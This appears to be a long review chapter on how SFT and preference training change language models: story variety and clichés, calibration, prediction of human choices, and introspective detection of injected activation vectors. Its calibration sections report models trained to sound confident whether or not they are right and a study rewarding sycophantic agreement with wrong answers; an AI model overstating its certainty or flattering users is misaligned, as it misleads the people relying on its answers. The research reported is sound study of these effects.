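Li and colleagues compared a language model's continuations of stories with the real endings. They used 3,023 stories published in The New Yorker between 1945 and 2019, 230 from a writing workshop, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points, after 40% to 90% of its sentences. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) then wrote the rest, five times for each cut.

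### Topic, emotion and style

To track the topic, they turned every sentence into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the distance, or jump, from each sentence to the next. The unevenness of a continuation is

unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps / mean jump

If four jumps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3, their mean is 1.0, and their standard deviation and unevenness are both 0.2. Jumps of 0.95, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.05 have the same mean but an unevenness of about 0.04. A story that stays on one scene and then skips ten years is therefore more uneven than one that moves at a steady pace.

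To measure emotion, Li and colleagues used a classifier that gave each sentence one of 28 labels. They focused on the shares of sentences labelled as surprise or curiosity, as conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust), and as neutral.

For style, they used vectors designed to represent how a sentence is written, whatever its subject. With S for the average similarity between sentences from two groups, the distance in style is

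distance = S(human, human) + S(model, model) − 2 · S(human, model)

The measure is close to zero when the model's sentences have the same spread of styles as the human ones. The researchers also measured how much style varied from story to story. The table shows the results for the New Yorker stories.

| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
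| Shortfall from human level | – | 8.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The finished model's stories changed topic slightly more per sentence than the human writers' did, but at a more regular pace. Shuffling the sentences lowered this unevenness by 0.023 in human continuations and by only 0.005 in the finished model's. The order of large and small shifts in topic evidently matters much more in the human writing than in the model's.

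The loss of emotion was selective, since sadness and fear were slightly more common after DPO than in the human stories. The classifier also has just 66% accuracy on four broad categories. Li and colleagues argue that its errors can only make human and model text look more alike, but this assumes that it makes the same errors on both.

### What DPO adds

DPO increased the shortfall in unevenness by 7.1 percentage points, as much as SFT did, and RLVR did not increase it further. DPO also roughly halved the share of sentences expressing surprise or curiosity, whereas conflict fell mostly during SFT. Variation in style among the five continuations of the same opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to 37% after DPO.

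DPO's effect on unevenness depended on the story that the model had to continue. On the workshop stories, unevenness fell from 0.098 to 0.080 during SFT and was 0.081 after DPO. On the StoryStar stories, it fell from 0.113 to 0.095 during SFT and then to 0.085 after DPO.

Whether the model's fiction seems "flat" also depends on which human writers it is compared with. On the workshop stories, post-training reduced the distance between the model's style and the human writers' from 0.088 to 0.018. The gap is largest for the New Yorker stories because they are the most emotional and the least like the model's default. Among human writers, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity differed by up to 17.8 points between the three sources. In the finished model's continuations, it differed by only 3.3 points, although the model had been prompted to keep the original tone, style and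 voice.

The comparison between base and SFT is harder to interpret, because the base model received only the unfinished story, while the other checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues therefore gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. This raised its unevenness on the New Yorker stories from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human level of 0.101 in this test. With the prompts matched, unevenness fell from 0.100 to 0.086 after SFT and to 0.079 after DPO, so SFT accounted for about two thirds of the fall and DPO for one third.

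The instruction explains much more of the change in style, accounting for most of the apparent collapse between the base model and SFT. It reduced the base model's variation between stories from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times, and SFT lowered it only to 0.52 times. A difference in prompts can't explain the change from SFT to DPO, since both checkpoints received the same prompt.

The sampling settings may also have distorted the base model's results. All checkpoints generated text at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely. The base model's New Yorker continuations averaged about 500 words in 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human writers. That looks more like rambling text than a vivid style, so the base model's high emotion scores are weak evidence that it writes drama well.

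Instruction-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families mostly differed from their base models in the same direction. Conflict, surprise and curiosity fell in all nine tests, and topic shifts became more even, though only barely for Gemma on two of the three sources. Style changed less consistently.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that post-training simply does what a good editor does, cutting excess and smoothing transitions. They point out that The New Yorker's stories were professionally edited, and the model moved away from them. But they did not ask anyone to read the continuations and make no claim about quality, so readers could still prefer a steady, calm story.

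### Original, pleasant or preferred

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked people to compare four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The poems came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two post-trained versions of it, Meta's Llama Instruct and the final Tulu 3 model. For each topic, West and Potts took five poems from each model and ran three separate contests. People saw pairs of poems and chose the more original one in one contest, the more pleasant one in another and the one they preferred in the third.

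The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics and none of the most pleasant ones. It wrote readers' favorite poem on one topic, but its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models. Its most original coffee poem described adenosine, receptors and neurotransmitters, while the post-trained models wrote about rich aromas and morning light.

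Across all the poems, the rank correlation with preference was −0.08 for originality and 0.34 for pleasantness. Preference training on judgements like these would favour pleasant poems and would neither penalise nor reward originality much. Originality could then disappear because nothing in the training objective would preserve it.

Each contest had only 60 comparisons, and each poem appeared in only eight on average, so a single striking poem could win a contest for its model. Readers may also call a poem original because it is strange or clumsy. Still, the same poems ranked differently depending on the question, which is good evidence that "better" is ambiguous here.

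The poetry contests can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, because each post-trained model had gone through both stages. West and Potts compared the stages using games that reward unpredictability. In one, the model chose a hiding place, and an opponent that knew the model's probability of choosing each place searched the most likely one. The model's wins minus its losses, as a share of rounds, fell from 51% for the 70-billion-parameter base model to 6% after Tulu's SFT and −30% after DPO. Both stages made the model more predictable in this game, which is a very different task from writing an original poem.

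### Elias and the lighthouse

Stories by language models are most obviously alike in their names and settings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories, with prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one word from a set of just 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. 404 Media reported that such stories have since spread to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites.

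The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. It was also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched the stories in the model's post-training data for the 11 words.

| Training stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

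They trace the clichés to the preference data because of these higher shares. But even there, 92% of the stories contained none of the words, so imitation of common examples can't explain why the finished models use them so often. The list also includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor", which can appear in a story without making it a cliché.

Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers in the DPO data, so the 8.0% can't show whether DPO rewarded these words. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would do little to increase the model's use of them. The higher share could also come from the models that wrote the chosen answers, which may already have used the same words often.

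Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, both common in the post-training stories, and towards the few stories that are safe. Another possibility is that preference training amplifies a slight favourite, as in the earlier example of three equally good jokes. Neither explanation has direct support yet. Counting lighthouses in stories written by the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show when they become common, and retraining without the 548 DPO stories that contain the words would test whether those stories are the cause.

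### Changing the sampling settings

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested whether raising the temperature makes stories from three Olmo 3 7B checkpoints more varied. They showed a judge a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and asked which of the two had a narrative more similar to the reference. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, they measured the model's similarity to itself as the share of times the judge picked that story.

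As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, this self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9% for the SFT checkpoint but barely changed for the DPO and final checkpoints. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely words, had no consistent effect on any of them.

A likely reason is that preference training makes some choices almost certain. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives two plot turns probabilities of 70% and 30%, the more likely one has a 98.6% chance at a temperature of 0.2 and a 70% chance at 1.0. If training has moved the probabilities to 99.9% and 0.1%, the less likely turn almost never appears at either temperature.

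D K and Hatzel also showed models the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories stayed much closer to one another than to human ones. Asking for several answers with probabilities worked better in the creative-writing tests in the previous section, though those tests measured variety differently.

The judge in the sampling tests was a small trained model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time. Human comparisons also support the main finding. When people compared a model's story with one by another model and one by a human, they judged the other model's story more similar 91% of the time.

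### What a 97% win rate means

The best evidence that post-training improves fiction comes from Olmo 3 7B. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare stories written for the same prompts, and it chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Those stories were also about 63% less varied in meaning than the base model's. The RL-Zero models, whose stories were no better than the base model's, kept nearly all of the variety.

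This improvement matters to users who want a story, because a base model often ignores the request or loses track of the plot. But this base model is easy to improve on. D K and Hatzel left the same model out of their study because it did not write coherent stories and kept exceeding the word limit. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled it at a low temperature, which may have made its stories more repetitive.

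The win rate therefore mostly shows that post-trained models can write a complete story on request. It can't show that their stories are more original, because even a perfect judge that sees only two stories at a time can't detect that the better one closely resembles the model's other fifteen.

Instruct's training used answers and preference judgements from GPT-4.1, a close relative of the judge, so a high score may partly reflect similar preferences in prose. That can't be the whole explanation, because Think learned from other models' reasoning traces and won just as often. D K and Hatzel also cite research in which model judges of creativity were inconsistent and biased.

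Automatic measures of originality are also inconclusive. D K and Hatzel describe one study that counted new word sequences and found that alignment made text less novel. They also describe a study with a similar measure that found post-training made text more novel. Other work they cite found that such counts don't match expert judgements. The most useful comparison would ask experienced readers to judge whole sets of stories from the SFT and DPO checkpoints, with separate questions about quality, originality and sameness.

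### Rewarding novelty

If ordinary preference data don't reward originality, developers can choose the pairs differently. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes one way to do this. The usual method samples several answers and pairs the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. The new method sets a quality threshold, then takes the most unusual answer above it as chosen and the least unusual answer below it as rejected. It can therefore choose a good but rare story over a slightly better one that the model already writes often. In tests on creative writing and invented personal profiles, this gave more variety than the other methods at any given level of quality.

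Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, kept the pairs and changed how much each one counts:

loss = w · DPO loss

w = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

The four scores describe the chosen answer and range from 0 to 1, and the λs set how much each score counts. Diversity measures how far the answer's meaning is from that of other preferred answers to the same prompt, and surprise measures how improbable the answer is under a separate language model. Novelty compares the spread of word meanings in the answer with the spread in those other answers. The quality score comes from a reward model. A pair with w = 0.9 counts nine times as much in training as one with w = 0.1, but the weight never changes which answer is treated as preferred.

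Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on about 42,000 pairs of human answers to creativity tests, with the answer that raters found more creative as the preferred one. Adding a weight for novelty, diversity or surprise to the training raised the model's score on that measure, with little loss of quality. Adding a weight for quality as well improved quality but reduced some of that gain.

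Models trained with ordinary DPO on the same pairs already scored higher than the existing chat models, including GPT-4o, on the creativity measures. This is strong evidence that DPO doesn't have to make writing conventional, and that its effect depends heavily on what the raters were asked to reward. The measures are weaker evidence that the weights help, because the weighted models were trained on nearly the same scores that were later used to evaluate them.

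People also compared the answers, without knowing that models had written them. They most often chose answers from the model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise, and chose its answers slightly less often when the quality weight was added. But the test had only 320 comparisons, about 16 for each of 20 pairings of models, and the task was to complete a sentence, not to write a story.

Ismayilzada and colleagues started from finished chat models and did not test the base versions, so it is unclear how much of the variety lost in post-training their method recovered. The creative models also seemed more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. The training data included tests of malicious creativity, in which a harmful idea could earn a high rating for being original.

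## Confidence and the prediction of human behaviour

A language model's probabilities can be useful even when nobody samples text from them. The pretraining loss is lowest when the probability of each continuation matches how often it occurs in real text, so a base model's probabilities are forecasts. Developers can use them to estimate whether an answer is right, and psychologists can use them to predict what a person will choose. Preference training does not reward accurate forecasts, although the penalty for moving away from the reference model may help preserve them.

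### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins B_m by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_m ( |B_m| / N ) · | accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m) |

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in a bin, and accuracy and confidence are averages over that bin. Suppose a model answers five questions with 90% confidence and gets four right, then answers another five with 70% confidence and gets two right. Its ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.7| = 0.20.

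If the model had given 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help identify the errors. Many studies therefore also report the AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Giving 60% for every answer would lower the AUC in the example from 0.71 to 0.5.

A model's confidence can be the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, or the figure it gives when someone asks how sure it is. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Users see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence, while software with access to the token probabilities can use those instead.

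### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 drew attention to the problem in 2023 with two plots of confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less well calibrated. The plots compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of RLHF, though people often cite them as evidence about it. Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documents for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

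Independent researchers Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured it in six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and ran each instruction-trained model both with its chat template and with the plain prompt they gave the base model. The table shows the ECE of the token probabilities.

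| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

(The paper says the scores cover all four options of each question, but some of its other error figures would then be impossible, so they probably cover only the chosen answer.)

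Most of the increase remains with the plain prompt, so that part comes from the weights rather than the chat format. The larger model in each family lost less calibration than the smaller one. Accuracy rose from 68.1% in the base models to 72.9% in the instruction-trained models with the template, even though confidence became a much worse guide to which answers were correct. These figures measure the combined effect of SFT and preference training.

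### What preference training adds

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of preference training by comparing SFT models with versions of the same models after PPO or DPO. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, the SFT models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained models gave mostly high ones. In their own PPO runs on six datasets, accuracy generally rose, but ECE got worse and AUC fell. The drop in AUC means that the confidence scores became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as being too high.

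Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B Instruct with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same seven tasks. SFT lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. This is a useful comparison of training objectives, but the setup differs from ordinary post-training. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the SFT examples came from the same kinds of task as the test. The rejected answers for DPO were random labels or empty strings, which are much less plausible than the rejected answers in real preference pairs.

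Xie and colleagues argue that SFT promotes calibration because it uses the same loss as pretraining. That holds only if the training examples resemble the questions the model is later asked. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning with SFT alone can harm calibration on other tests.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the wrong factual answers to which successive Tulu 3 checkpoints assigned a probability of at least 95%. SFT made these confident errors more common, and DPO and RLVR increased them further. The paper's tables are inconsistent about the number of errors and about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, so only the direction of the change in confident errors is usable. It suggests that SFT on general conversations and preference training can both contribute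 to overconfidence.

### Why confidence rises

Leng and colleagues trace overconfidence to reward models. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the answer was marked as worse in the original dataset. Training a language model with such a reward encourages it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

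However, the ordinary PPO runs used prompts that did not ask for confidence scores, and calibration still got worse. The reward model can't have caused this by rewarding high confidence scores directly. It may have given higher rewards to confident wording in ordinary answers, and this confidence then carried over to the scores, or something else about the training may have raised confidence.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested a more extreme reward, using GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using words that express certainty. The ECE of its token probabilities on MMLU rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The run was short, and the starting model, which the paper calls a base model, seems to have been instruction-trained already. Even so, rewarding confident language evidently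 doesn't always make token probabilities much more extreme.

As the previous sections showed, preference training can turn a modest preference between two answers into near certainty. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose that this effect generalises to token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. This fits the overconfidence they observed in models trained with DPO and RLHF, but they did not trace how training on pairs of long answers changes the probabilities of single letters.

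Huang and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence inside the network by converting the residual stream at every layer into token probabilities. In Mistral 7B, the top token's lead stayed near zero through about 85% of the layers and then grew sharply. They conclude that overconfidence arises late, but they selected only answers that ended with at least 95% confidence, and the lead grew in the same way for right and wrong answers. The result therefore shows where confident answers form in general, not which layers post-training changed. The entropy neurons described earlier are also in the last layers and could contribute.

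### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence in the chat format. They presented each of the four options for an MMLU question either as the assistant's answer or as part of the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in three ways. The first, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when it has to judge the answer. For the other two, they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

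Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the assistant's rather than the user's, by an average of 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 135% to 243% for answers from the user and 198% to 315% for answers from the assistant. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points.

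Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, with more confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is good. But the researchers chose the answers in this test, so the bias depends on where an answer appears in the chat, not on whether the model produced it. The wording may also have contributed, because the question about percentages referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The test compared only finished models, so it can't show whether SFT or preference training creates the bias.

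Asking models to state their confidence as a percentage did not fix their overconfidence. With the chat template, stated percentages had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than P(True) in all six models. However, a 2023 study that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-trained models, so the better measure seems to depend on the model and the question.

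### Repairs and their costs

The easiest fix is to present the model's answer as if the user had supplied it, then ask the model for its confidence. For P(True), this lowered the average ECE by 0.098, roughly half the gap between the base and instruction-trained models on that measure. It requires an extra query for each answer but no training.

A developer with access to token probabilities can also correct them after training. Sahoo used 200 questions with known answers to fit a formula that adjusts the probabilities of the four options. The adjustment reduced ECE by 40% to 64% and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points. It does not change the confidence that users read in the text, and the formula may need refitting for other kinds of question.

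Further SFT can improve calibration by changing the model itself. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions and reduced their ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% without making them perform worse. The choice of training text can affect accuracy. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* used label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on tokens other than the one in the example. This reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

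Xiao and colleagues found that further fine-tuning to gain accuracy made calibration worse again. They describe an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible, and add a loss term to limit the miscalibration. The threshold reflects what a given kind of model can learn. It isn't a mathematical limit on ECE, since a model that always reported its overall accuracy as its confidence could have an ECE of zero at any accuracy.

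Developers can also change preference training. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on better answers and low scores on worse ones. On GSM8K, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7. Another version leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward during training:

r = r̂ + 2 ( r̂ − r_avg )( s − 0.5 )

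Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r_avg is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to a reward one unit above average and subtracts 0.8 from a reward one unit below it. Neither method needs correct answers to train on, but both rely on the preference data or the reward model to identify good answers. A wrong answer that scores well therefore still gets more reward when the model is confident.

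Huang and colleagues cap the preference margin in DPO and lower the cap when the reference model is uncertain. The cap made little difference after one pass through the data but more after several. This is expected, because the cap takes effect only when the margin is large.

ECE can improve without confidence becoming more useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded well-calibrated stated confidence. Their ECE improved but their AUC got worse, as in the example of a model that always gives 60%. The models had produced only a few different confidence values during training. Running SFT first to encourage a wider range of values improved both measures and preserved accuracy.

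### Predicting what people do

A model's predictions of human behaviour can also be well or badly calibrated. If 70% of people in some situation choose the safe option, a good forecast gives that option a 70% probability, even if the other option is better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychological experiments.

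The experiments cover gambles, economic games, memory, moral dilemmas, learning from rewards and many other subjects. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions and every earlier response. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it did not. The model reads the transcript up to each response and assigns a probability to what the person did next. Its score is the average negative log-likelihood:

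NLL = −(1/N) Σ_i log p( response i | transcript so far )

The person's actual response adds 0.22 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 80%, and 3.00 if the model gave it 5%, so a lower score is better.

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families at predicting human behaviour. For each experiment, they divided the difference in negative log-likelihood by its standard deviation to get an effect size, Cohen's d, and then averaged over experiments. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by 0.11 and reasoning models by 0.14. These effects are small, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison. The chat template doesn't explain the difference, because the main results used plain transcripts and adding the template made predictions worse.

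The gap has grown in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the gap didn't grow because pretraining became worse at capturing human behaviour. Binz and colleagues suggest that newer post-training has a stronger effect, but they don't identify which change in Qwen's training is responsible.

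### Whether the models are merely less random

Post-trained models might make the same predictions as base models but with too much confidence. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that assigns A a probability of 70% has an average NLL of 0.61, while one that assigns it 95% has an average NLL of 0.93. Both models rank A first, so both correctly predict the choices of 70% of the people.

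If overconfidence were the whole explanation, post-training would not change accuracy. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that post-trained models also predicted people's choices less accurately, so post-training must have changed which response some models assigned the highest probability. The check doesn't show how much of the NLL gap comes from overconfidence. Fitting a temperature to each model before comparing NLLs would help separate the two effects.

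Overconfidence probably accounts for part of the gap. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human answers, found that instruction tuning improved predictions when most people agreed and made them worse when people were strongly divided. A model that concentrates its probability on one answer would show this pattern.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found a difference that overconfidence explains less well. They used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict 10,050 decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each game, they compared how strongly the two models' predictions correlated with what people did. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same plain prompt, the base model still did better about five times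 as often as it did worse.

The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, but clearly lost from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models predict what people ought to do. In single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to game theory's equilibrium solutions, which also matched people's choices fairly well. Over several rounds, people react to earlier events, including by retaliating and returning favours, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less well.

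Another possibility is that base models are better at continuing a long record of someone's behaviour. This would also fit Psych-201, whose transcripts contain each participant's earlier responses. It could explain why Binz and colleagues found losses in every domain, including risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found gains on single lotteries.

### Which stage makes the predictions worse

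Neither study of human choices isolates the effect of preference training. Binz and colleagues suggest that RLHF moves models away from the aim of modelling human language, and Shapira and colleagues point to judges who reward cooperative and fair answers. Both explanations are plausible, but SFT could have the same effect by training models to imitate the answers of a sensible assistant.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 on risky choices and found that neither DPO nor the final training stage systematically changed which gambles the models chose. But a model can predict people's choices without making the same choices itself. Running the Psych-201 test on the same checkpoints would show whether DPO makes a model worse at predicting human behaviour.

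Post-training can also improve such predictions if it uses suitable data. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from an earlier, smaller version of their collection. On new tasks, it predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28, about twice the loss from ordinary post-training. Giving models a participant's age, education and other personal details improved or worsened their predictions by no more than 0.02.

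## Reporting on internal states: an ability that appears with DPO

Preference training can also add an ability, and in the clearest case a model learns to report that someone has altered its activations. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 can't do this reliably after SFT but can sometimes do it after DPO. Controlled training runs link the change to DPO's comparison between chosen and rejected answers.

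### The concept-injection experiment

The experiment comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who tested Anthropic's Claude models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated it on open models. They first compute a vector for a concept c, such as bread:

v_c = h(c) − average of h over 100 unrelated words

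Here h(c) is the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about c". They then add α · v_c to the residual stream at the same layer while the model processes a different prompt. In that prompt, they tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

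Another language model grades the answers. The detection rate is the share of trials with an injection in which the model claims to notice one, and the false positive rate is the share of trials without an injection in which it makes the same claim. Identification means naming the right concept. The main score is

score = detection rate − false positive rate

A model that says "yes" in 40% of both kinds of trial scores zero. Identification is less informative than detection, because adding a "bread" vector can make a model say "bread" regardless of the question, while the vector has no such direct link to the word "yes".

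At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 38.2% of injections, averaged over 500 concepts, with no false positives. Its detection rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time, including garlic every time, and never detected 63 others, including silk. The absence of false positives also depends on the prompt's wording. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and found that calling one "Trial 30" reliably produced a false positive in which Gemma claimed a thought about apples.

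### Training runs that isolate the preference pairs

Base models report detecting an injection whether or not there is one. Gemma's base model did so in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one at all but the highest injection strength. In Olmo 3.1, false positives stayed common after SFT and fell to nearly zero after DPO.

To find out which part of DPO was responsible for the ability, Macar and colleagues added small matrices to the model and trained them on 5,000 of Olmo's preference pairs. Most runs started from the SFT checkpoint and differed only in the objective or in which answer counted as chosen. The table gives the score in percentage points and the share of injections that the model both detected and named.

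| Model | Score | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Different loss on the same pairs | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO on the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| SFT on chosen answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on chosen answers, with KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
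| SFT on rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 | 1.0% |

SFT on the chosen answers is the most important control, which most studies of preference training lack. It used the same good answers and starting point as standard DPO but didn't produce the ability, so imitating good answers isn't enough. Adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't help either, which rules out the idea that DPO works by keeping the model close to the reference. DPO also worked almost as well with no reference model.

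The "different loss" stops pushing a pair apart once the chosen answer leads by one unit of average log-probability per token:

loss = max( 0, 1 − [ log π(y_c|x)/|y_c| − log π(y_r|x)/|y_r| ] ) + 0.5 · KL

Its success shows that the effect doesn't depend on DPO's particular formula, and the run on the base model shows that SFT isn't a necessary first step. Macar and colleagues also shuffled the pairs, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in each with 50% probability. This kept the texts and the loss but removed any consistent preference, and the score was close to zero. Reversing every pair gave a worse score than SFT, so it matters which answer the model learns to prefer.

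The subject of the pairs matters much less. Training on any one of eight kinds of data gave a positive score, from 3.8 for safety to 14.9 for multilingual data, and leaving out any one kind still gave at least 8.3. Training only on pairs about mathematics gave 7.8, although such pairs are unlikely to teach a model how to talk about injected thoughts. The ability therefore seems to be a side effect of learning to prefer some answers over others. It may not need human judgement either, because much of Olmo 3's preference data was made by ranking a large model's answers above a small model's.

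However, the effect depends on β. The score was 14.4 with β at 0.1, but 5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best score was 4.6, compared with 38.2 for Google's post-trained version. DPO can evidently produce some of this ability, but most of Gemma's must come from more training or different training.

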